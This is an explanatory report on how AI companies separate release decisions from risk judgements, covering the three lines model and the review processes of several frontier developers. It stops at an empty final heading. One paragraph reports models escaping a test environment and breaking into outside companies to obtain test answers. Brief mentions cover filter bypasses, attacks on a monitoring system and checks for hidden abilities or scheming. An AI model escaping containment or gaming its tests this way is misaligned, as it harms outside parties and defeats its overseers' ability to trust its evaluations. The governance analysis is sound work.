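# Independent risk review of AI deployment decisions inside AI companies

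## Why developers separate release decisions from risk judgements

Independent risk review means that people other than those who want to release an AI model judge how dangerous it is. It matters most at frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies build their models, test them for danger and decide when customers get them, largely under policies they wrote themselves. Banks and airlines faced a similar problem earlier, and many of the remedies available to AI companies, such as risk officers, internal auditors and board committees, come from those industries.

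### A launch date and an unclear test

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, plans to release a new model on 14 May, a date its product lead has promised to large customers. Nine days before the release, the testing team reports the results of a biology trial. Forty volunteers without laboratory training attempted a planning task that stands in for part of the work of making a dangerous virus. Twenty had the model and twenty had only a search engine. Eleven of the volunteers with the model finished, compared with seven of the others. In groups this small, a gap like that would arise fairly often by chance, so the team cannot tell whether the model helps. The product lead takes the result to mean that nobody has shown a danger, while the head of testing thinks a danger has not been ruled out. A bigger trial would take five weeks, so an executive has to decide whether to delay the release.

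Real companies have been in roughly this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Deployment means putting a model into use. Larkfield's launch on 14 May is external deployment, to customers and the public. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff, and it often starts earlier. Larkfield's engineers have been writing code with the model since March. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites a real example, Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A review that begins just before launch is too late to prevent problems during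 this earlier internal use.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as the volunteer trial. A safeguard is a protection against harm, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing viruses. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. If Larkfield's testers get past the filter in 4 of 60 attempts, the executive needs to know how much the model could help an attacker who must first get past the filter but can try more than 60 times. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls on companies to report test results from before and after adding safeguards. An outsider who sees only the later results cannot tell whether the model is harmless or is dangerous but has a good filter.

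A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Sign-off is formal approval by a named person or body, without which a deployment may not proceed. Larkfield might have a framework that forbids release of any model that gives novices "meaningful help" with weapons, and a rule that the executive must sign off, but neither would settle what the executive should do about eleven against seven.

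Besides weapons, the harms at stake include cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' own security analyses, which report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in such attacks. Models can also act outside their instructions, and *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes incidents at two companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, unnoticed at the time. AI can also harm users in everyday ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists false medical information, buggy code, addiction and the facilitation of self-harm.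 A single piece of bad health advice does far less harm than a pandemic, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that such harms probably grow with the number of users.

### Four jobs

Larkfield's launch involves four jobs. Somebody builds the model, somebody measures its risk, and somebody decides whether to release it. Somebody should also check afterwards that the process worked, for instance that the filter the testers attacked is the one that shipped. In a young company, the same dozen people can end up doing all four without anyone having planned it.

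The jobs of measuring risk and deciding on release can merge in ways that are easy to miss. Testers who end a report with the words "safe to launch" have moved from measuring to deciding. Eleven against seven is a measurement, but skill in running trials does not settle whether a company should accept some chance of helping a murderer in return for revenue and whatever good the model does. An executive who wants to ship might also ask the team to rerun the numbers without the two volunteers who once took a biology course, which lets the decision influence the measurement. Engineers who write tests for a model they trained will tend to test for the failures they already thought of while training it. If the people who ran the review in May also investigate the accident in July, Larkfield has no real check on their work.

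The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, contains a similar division. A company counts as meeting its standard on responsibilities if, among other things:

- the executives who run research and product also own the risks that their work creates;
- a different executive, who must not also run research or product, supports and monitors the handling of those risks, including by conducting risk assessments;
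- a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the whole;
- an internal audit head or equivalent tells that body whether the process is adequate.

Smaller companies may use a less extensive scheme. The scheme closely resembles the three lines model, which banks use to divide the same work. It does not list the release decision separately. The European Commission covers that decision elsewhere in the chapter. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must explain to the EU's AI Office why it thinks so, what conditions would invalidate its reasoning, and how it reached the decision.

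### Who gains, who pays and who holds the evidence

One reason to separate release decisions from risk judgements is that the person who gains from a release may bear little of the harm it causes. Larkfield's product lead gets the credit, and perhaps a bonus, if the model ships on 14 May, but if the model helps someone make a virus, most of the victims will be people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues write that users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the risks of outcomes they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest".

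The two sets of interests overlap only partly. A disaster would bring lawsuits and ruin Larkfield's reputation, and Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that preventing accidents is one way to reduce litigation. But Larkfield's owners can lose at most what the company is worth, and the product lead can lose a job, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. The executive who decides also answers for revenue, so moving the decision up from the product team weakens the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

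This matters more because the evidence comes mostly from the company, which has considerable freedom in how it produces that evidence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. Larkfield, for example, might innocently choose forty volunteers over four hundred because forty fitted the schedule.

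The company also decides when a test is due. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning system, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for its Gemini 3 Pro model. A reporter asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results). Model Republic infers that the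 updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Google may well have tested the update properly, but Google itself judged whether the update was new enough to need fresh tests and whether the tests it had were good enough.

Even when outsiders do the testing, the developer can control how long they get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. According to the standard SecureBio reports against, independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

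The write-up of a risk assessment can also mislead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of reports that describe a model's score as "above human average" without identifying the humans. Larkfield could truthfully write that its trial "found no statistically significant effect", and readers would not learn that the volunteers with the model had done better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and disclose selectively, though it treats this as a general disclosure problem that outside audits can reduce.

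The temptation grows if a rival already sells a similar model with weaker filters, because the product lead can then argue that loosening Larkfield's filters adds almost nothing to total risk worldwide. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* counters that a company can rarely measure a rival's model or safeguards accurately, and so may convince itself of this when it is false.

A team can bias a risk judgement without anyone lying, because it makes many small choices under a deadline and an interest in one outcome can tilt them all slightly in the same direction. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also includes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back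 models when it needs to slow down. One person's account of a company's pace cannot show that a particular launch was unsafe, though Robinson was well placed to see how the reports were produced.

Freedman and Hadfield compare AI with older industries. Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, drug companies do not make the final judgement on their own trials, and public companies do not certify their own accounts. The comparison is advocacy, since Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed outside verifiers. It seems right about incentives but is weaker on method, because evaluators often cannot predict from a test how an AI model will behave in the world, and having someone else run the test does not solve that problem.

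### "The builders know it best"

An obvious objection to independent review is that the people who built a model understand it better than any reviewer. Suppose an engineer on Larkfield's product team remembers that the model's web search tool was broken during the volunteer trial. The trial then probably understates what the model can do, and a reviewer from another department might never find out. The case for private verifiers, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports it, includes a similar complaint about governments: legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the labs do, and fixed rules fall behind the technology. Schuett adds that external auditors may lack context and usually see only a snapshot, and that critics of the three lines model in other industries find it bureaucratic and expensive. Five weeks of extra testing also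 means that customers wait five weeks longer for a product that may do them a lot of good.

Larkfield can still use the builders' knowledge without letting them judge the risk. The engineer tells the testing team about the broken search tool and the team reruns the trial, but the engineer has no say in what the result means. In Schuett's version, the people closest to a risk still manage it day to day, while specialists outside the product team help and challenge them.

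Outsiders can learn much of what a system's builders know if the company gives them access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The pilot was small, covered only one system, and did not test whether separate reviewers make better release decisions. But it is evidence against the idea that only the builders can find what is wrong, and it fits the claim in *The Watchtower Imperative* that familiarity creates blind spots.

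Developers accept some of this. OpenAI has said that outside assessors are well placed, in certain contexts, to review the methods and evidence a lab relies on. It has also let several organisations read a model's written reasoning to check whether the model was hiding its abilities or scheming. Six companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

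Two parts of the objection still hold. First, Charnock and colleagues grant that embedded assessments take up staff time on both sides and may slow or displace other work. Contract templates and a dedicated liaison would reduce this burden but not eliminate it. Second, reviewers still depend on other people for information, and those people may have reasons to withhold it. Schuett cites research on the three lines model finding that monitoring staff may not realise they see only what the business side chooses to show them. If Larkfield's engineer never mentions the broken search tool, an independent testing team will get the same misleading result the product team would have got.

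## The three lines model and how it maps onto an AI company

Banks have worked for more than two decades on the conflict of interest that Larkfield faces, and they usually address it with the three lines model. The first line is the teams that create and own the risk, the second is the specialists who set limits and challenge those teams, and the third is the internal auditors who check both.

Nobody is sure who invented the three lines model. Schuett reports theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. By 2003 Britain's financial regulator had noted that many firms used "three lines of defence", and regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, published the best-known version in 2013. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland,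 which Schuett cites, 88% said their organisation had adopted the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions.

### What each line does and to whom it reports

The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) assigns the first line to operational managers, who own the risks their work creates and design and run the procedures, called controls, that keep those risks in check. These managers run the trading desk at a bank, and the teams that train and sell the AI model at Larkfield. Management sets up risk and compliance teams as the second line. They help the operational managers, write policies, monitor whether the controls work and warn of new risks, and they report mainly to management. Internal auditors, the third line, test whether everybody else is doing their part and report to the governing body, usually the board of directors.

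The IIA (2020) later dropped the word "defense", reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection. The revised text, the *Three Lines Model*, makes operational managers and risk specialists both part of management. It treats the lines as roles that operate at the same time, and one team or person may hold both first and second line roles.

The board sets how much risk the company will accept and gives management the authority and money to act. Management reports to the board on results and risk. Internal auditors report to the board separately. The board hires and fires their head, approves their work plan and meets them without executives present. The chief risk officer, the executive who leads the risk specialists, may also have a direct line to the board, and some regulators require one.

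In the 2013 version of the model, the IIA wrote that second-line risk specialists "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board. In the 2020 version, it explained more fully that their advice and challenge are part of how management makes its decisions, so no reporting line can make them fully independent of management. Internal auditors protect their own independence by staying out of management decisions and by declining to vouch for anything they recently ran. If Larkfield's head of audit helps design the virus filter in March, the board needs someone else to tell it in May whether the filter works.

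The institute replaced its position paper again in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new statement keeps the core structure and covers independence and coordination in more detail. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) stresses that a head of audit who takes on second line work needs safeguards. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) finds little new substance and raises the concern that a companion statement lets auditors gradually take on the risk team's work. Both organizations have a stake in this argument, since the IIA represents auditors and Protecht sells software to risk teams.

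### Schuett's version for AI companies

Schuett assigned the roles for large technology firms, such as Google or Microsoft, and for medium-sized research labs. His examples of such labs, in 2022, were OpenAI and DeepMind.

| Line | Job | Reports to | Large technology firm | Research lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Builds AI models and manages their risks | Senior executives, and through them the board | Managers of AI products, up to the executive in charge of product development | Research leads, up to the executive in charge of research |
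| Second | Supports, monitors and challenges the first line | Chief executive and the board's risk committee, through the chief risk officer | Existing risk and legal teams, with a wider remit | A new risk team, or named staff in other teams, plus the legal team |
| Third | Tests whether the first two lines work | The board's audit committee | AI specialists inside the existing internal audit team | A new internal audit team, or at least one auditor |

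Schuett would make one executive responsible for the first line, because when several people share a responsibility, nobody tends to take it. For the same reason, he advises large firms against setting up a separate risk team for AI. They already have risk teams, but those teams focus mostly on lawsuits and reputation, so the firms need to broaden what they cover.

The legal team belongs to the first line if it decides whether a product complies with the law, and to the second if it only writes opinions for the people who decide. The same test is useful for safety teams. Schuett is wary of assigning them to the second line, though they seem like obvious candidates, because in practice they rarely think of risk management as their responsibility.

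Schuett's advice on auditing differs for large technology firms and research labs. The large technology firms all seem to have internal audit teams, but these teams do not focus on the harm AI could do to society. A firm can therefore add a sub-team or train a few auditors, and keep the existing reporting line to the board. Research labs usually had people who understood AI very well but no internal audit team, so they have to create both the team and its reporting line to the board. He adds that auditors who specialise in AI were still rare.

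An AI auditor could attack a model to see whether earlier testers missed anything, or look for ways around the company's policies. Schuett also wants auditors to check whether the three lines are working.

### One failed test, from the lab to the board

Larkfield's testers got past the virus filter in 4 of 60 attempts. Suppose that the company's safety framework counts this as a failure, and that the testers work for the head of research, which puts them in the first line.

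The product lead owns the risk, so the product lead's engineers have to repair the filter. They block the four prompts that got past it and rerun them. The filter now stops all four, and somebody marks the problem as fixed. But a fifth phrasing might still get through, and the finding could easily be lost because nobody outside the team has heard about the problem.

If the testers do tell the risk team, its specialists should ask whether new prompts can get past the repaired filter, and how much the model revealed when the testers got past the original one. They might instead accept an engineer's confident answer. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, describe a similar failure at the French bank Société Générale, where the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Control staff noticed irregularities and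 made several inquiries, but Kerviel lied to them and none of them challenged him hard enough.

The chief risk officer then has to fit the result into a report for the chief executive and the board's risk committee, alongside dozens of other risks. "Virus filter 93% effective, improvements under way" would be true, since the filter stopped 56 of 60 attempts, but most directors would overlook it. Arndorfer and Minto write that at the Swiss bank UBS, general reports watered down the news that the investment bank was accumulating American mortgage securities, and top management did not learn the true exposure.

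Internal audit gives the board another way to learn the same facts. An auditor could pick ten failed tests from the spring, ask for proof that each repair worked, and discover that the engineers had only rerun four old prompts. But auditors check periodically, in the areas they have ranked as most risky, and misuse testing may not be on this year's list. They can also report late. UBS's auditors found weaknesses in the critical mortgage desk's controls, then took months to finish the report. With Larkfield's launch days away, internal audit is much more likely to catch a bad habit than to stop this release.

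Someone also has to combine the reports. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals on whether their organisations do this in a coordinated way. Only 9% reported a mature effort, and 60% said their organisation was in the early stages or had not begun.

Even if the finding reaches the board intact, the three lines model has no rule for what should happen to the launch. Neither the 2013 nor the 2020 text gives risk specialists a veto. They advise and challenge management, which makes the decision. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive, but Larkfield has to write its own rule if it wants a failed misuse test to block a release automatically.

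### Criticisms from banking

UBS and Société Générale both had control staff whose job was to catch these problems. Arndorfer and Minto trace such failures partly to pay. Banks rewarded the first line for profit, and the bonus system had no obvious way to reward traders who kept to the rules but made little profit. Arndorfer and Minto suggest that banks pay smaller bonuses, and only to people who have met a control target.

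They find the second line weak in two ways. Most risk teams formally report to the board but deal with senior management daily, and over time they can adopt the risk-takers' views. Risk staff also tend to be more junior and earn less than the risk-takers, so banks struggle to recruit people who can find the flaws in a complicated valuation model. An AI company will have a similar difficulty if its best researchers would rather build models than review them. Schuett expects companies to have trouble finding people who know both AI and risk management, and to end up training experts in one to do the other.

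Another criticism is that several layers of checking create a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018): "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Larkfield's engineers might test less carefully because they know the risk team will look, while the risk team assumes that the engineers have tested carefully. The three lines model is meant to address the same danger. In 2013 the IIA warned of risk groups that spend their time debating whose job a task is, and proposed clear roles as the solution. Whether the model reduces the danger or adds to it probably depends on whether each group has a specific task that the others do not. For example, a second team adds more by rerunning a test than by reading the same test report as the first team.

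Blurred roles also played a part in the British banking scandals. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, a parliamentary commission found in 2013 that the lines had blurred and that staff who brought in revenue had far more status than those in compliance, risk and audit. The 2020 revision of the model fits poorly with that finding, since it allows one person to hold first and second line roles. This flexibility helps a company too small to staff three separate groups, but it also gives a large company an excuse not to separate them.

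Arndorfer and Minto propose adding a fourth line, made up of external auditors and government bank supervisors. Both already examine banks from outside, but the proposal would give them a defined place in the bank's control system and have them exchange information regularly with the internal auditors. A supervisor who learned of UBS's unfinished audit report, for instance, might have asked why it was taking so long. Arndorfer and Minto concede that more disclosure can backfire if it makes people behave worse or exposes confidential information. In 2013 the IIA had also said that outsiders could count as additional lines, but that they generally gather less information about risk than the company's own staff do. Applying the proposal to AI companies would require an outside body with access comparable to a bank supervisor's.

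Defenders of the model mostly answer that the banks ran it badly. The parliamentary commission wanted the lines properly separated, with particular non-executive directors personally responsible for them, and did not recommend scrapping the model. In a 2017 paper quoted in ICAS's *Internal audit*, Britain's internal auditors call the model "not a silver bullet" and say that much depends on the standing and resources of the audit team. Schuett reports that Davies and Zhivitskaya cite the argument that a fourth line would overcomplicate the system and that neither firms nor regulators want a new structure. They consider the three lines model the most carefully worked-out system available.

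These replies are reasonable, but almost any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. If large, heavily regulated banks keep implementing the model badly, that counts against its design. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review of the model in financial markets, acknowledges that problems large and small kept occurring despite continued work, and that people periodically blamed the design, the implementation or both. The Risk.net article *The three lines of defence* describes a "love-hate relationship" between bank risk managers and the model, partly because it is so hard to put into practice.

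Schuett looked for studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk and found none of high quality. Some research covers internal audit alone. One survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett counts past scandals as weak evidence against the model and its popularity as weak evidence for it. He also doubts that results from other industries would apply directly to AI companies, because AI companies do more research and their products create a wider range of risks.

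### How far AI companies have adopted it

In 2022 Schuett found no sign in public documents that the large technology firms or the research labs had adopted the model. The most detailed later evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI. They scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

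The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a framework that does not mention the practice, to 100%, with 50% for one that covers it moderately well but has important gaps. Vague language such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, another scored everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

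Three of the criteria roughly correspond to the second and third lines: whether a central team coordinates all AI risk management, whether anyone has the job of challenging management's decisions, and whether internal auditors are involved.

| Company | Central risk team | Challenge to management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
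| Meta | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Naver | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |

No company scores above 50% on any of the three. OpenAI gets 50% for challenge because its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews risk evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. OpenAI does not score higher partly because leadership can also decide without the group. Microsoft gets 50% for internal audit because it states that its framework falls under the company's normal governance, including independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff followed procedure.

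Anthropic has the clearest equivalent of a chief risk officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It scores 75% on a separate criterion for such a role, while eight companies score zero. But the RSO both approves deployments and oversees how the company carries out its framework. Stelling and colleagues could not say whether the job belongs to the first line or the second. The parliamentary commission complained about this kind of blurring between the lines.

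Companies' written policies include outside review more often than internal audit. SaferAI gives G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, 90% for promising yearly external audits, but it also helped write G42's framework, so that score deserves some caution. SaferAI gives Anthropic 75% for a roughly annual third-party review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether those procedures work.

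Low scores on governance are harder to excuse than low scores on analysing and evaluating risk. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the typical company scores 20%. For risk analysis and evaluation, matching the best scores would give only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that already exist elsewhere, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

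The scores describe documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. Meta and Amazon get zero for internal audit because their frameworks do not mention internal auditors, yet Schuett's search suggests that large technology firms all have them. Google DeepMind lost points when a new version of its framework replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", although the councils may have carried on as before. Practice can also fall short of the document, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. A company earns points for describing a process whether or not the process is any good, and the scores predate the policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues accept that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company that does more than its document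 describes from one that does less.

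## How a release review works, from test results to sign-off

In a release review, a company uses test results to decide whether to release, delay or withhold a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the steps they follow. At both companies, specialists assess the risk and executives decide whether to accept it, though at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shares in the decision.

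The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants to require during training.

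The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the higher of its two danger thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for cyberattacks.

### What starts a review

Someone must first decide whether a change is big enough to need a review. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model at the High threshold makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and a model at the Critical threshold creates new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

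OpenAI promises a review when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards documentation does not cover. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and big changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further on their own data. Small updates count only if the model's abilities jump unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

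Larkfield's new model would clearly need a review under these rules. A June update connecting the same model to laboratory software would be harder to classify, and if the company wrongly decided that the update didn't need a review, none of the later steps would happen. OpenAI made a related mistake in 2026. It was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That decision was about monitoring, not release, but a release review that starts from a forecast of a model's abilities can fail in the same way.

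Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it offers to the public. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of the new model.

Anthropic publicly describes each step in approving a Risk Report, but gives much less detail about how it approves a single model launch. For a launch, it promises only that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

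### Who writes the evidence file and who challenges it

At OpenAI the file has two parts. One part, the Capabilities Report, covers what the model can do. Testers begin with automated evaluations, and for each one OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, along with the best available tools, to imitate a determined attacker. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

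After reading this report, the SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive collects evidence that is slower and more expensive to gather, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. Larkfield's result of eleven volunteers against seven looks like a good candidate for a deep dive, which would be the five-week trial.

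The Safeguards Report should list the ways severe harm could come about, match each one to specific safeguards, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, estimate the residual risk, and state any notable limitations. Larkfield's four successful attacks out of 60 would belong here, along with how much the model revealed in each. OpenAI no longer relies on rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed, and says it assesses each safeguard more thoroughly.

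OpenAI does not say in the framework which team writes the two reports. Its preparedness team would be the natural author, but whether that team still exists is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

At Anthropic, subject matter experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They describe the threats, test results and safeguards, and estimate how much risk is left. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, so the people who assess the danger also draft the argument for accepting it.

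The drafters then ask colleagues for criticism, particularly of weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic says it will "usually" ask trusted outsiders too. OpenAI leaves most of this criticism to the SAG, which may seek independent expert opinions but does not have to. Neither company assigns a named person to argue against the release.

Criticism of the tests is useful only if the people who decide on the release see it. Anthropic (2026) gives an example from the first year of its policy, when some of its evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The testers disclosed this in their internal report, so anyone who approved the results could have known that the scores might be too low and asked about it. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate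 to be low.

The public usually sees a different document, the system card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), health advice, deception, external alignment tests and other topics before it reaches the preparedness thresholds on page 71. Even a long card may not include what the SAG advised or how leadership responded.

### Who recommends and who decides

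Once the SAG has both reports, it judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. It can also consider similar models from other companies. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

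The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk, and can reject the SAG's advice. The SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a launch by never finishing its review, because leadership can act without it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has final say within the group.

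OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, says the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company also promises to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. But the document refers readers to the 2025 framework for the details of who decides, so the leadership bound by this rule still has the final say on what risk is acceptable.

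At Anthropic, the draft and the feedback go for approval to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. If both must approve, the RSO has something close to a veto, but Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree. The RSO also runs the policy, and so is not independent of the process.

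If Larkfield used OpenAI's system, a safety group could recommend the five-week trial nine days before launch, and the chief executive could still release the model on 14 May. Under Anthropic's system, the chief executive would also need one other officer to agree.

### Who hears about the decision and who can reverse it

Anthropic promises to promptly send the approved Risk Report, the decisions and the internal feedback to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without equity in the company. Internal criticism can therefore reach people above the chief executive even if it didn't change the decision. At least 200 employees get the full final report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. These readers get the report after it is approved, so they have no formal part in the decision, although they can object to it.

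Executives decide, with one exception. The board and the trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. A board committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI does not promise to send the board every recommendation that leadership rejects, and directors are unlikely to use these powers in a disagreement they don't know about.

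Staff at both companies can report suspected breaches of the rules. Anthropic allows anonymous reports, and a complaint about the RSO must be able to reach a board member. But staff may disagree with a decision that breaks no rule. If Larkfield's chief executive followed every step and still made a reckless decision, there might be no breach to report.

### How Google DeepMind and Microsoft compare

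METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features companies' policies share, but some companies say much more about it than others. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for its intended use. Google releases the model only after an "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate.

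On paper, that process can stop a release, since approval has to come first. But Google no longer names the body that gives approval, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is independent of the product team. Google is clearer about testing. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes evaluations for release decisions that are run by teams outside the model's development group. Those teams keep their test questions from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to the test.

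Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025), staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. Staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates make the final decision.

| Company | Recommender | Decider | Veto holder | Appeal |
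|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | No reviewer; the board can reverse a decision | None described for the SAG; staff can report breaches |
| Anthropic | Experts who draft the Risk Report, with colleagues' feedback | Chief executive and RSO | Apparently the RSO; also the board and the trust if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | None described for the drafters, but their critics' feedback goes to the board and the trust |
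| Google DeepMind | Not named | An unnamed "governance function" | The same body | None described |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | No separate reviewer | None described for the assessors; staff can report concerns |

None of the four describes a formal way for reviewers to take a lost argument to a higher body before the model ships.

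### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

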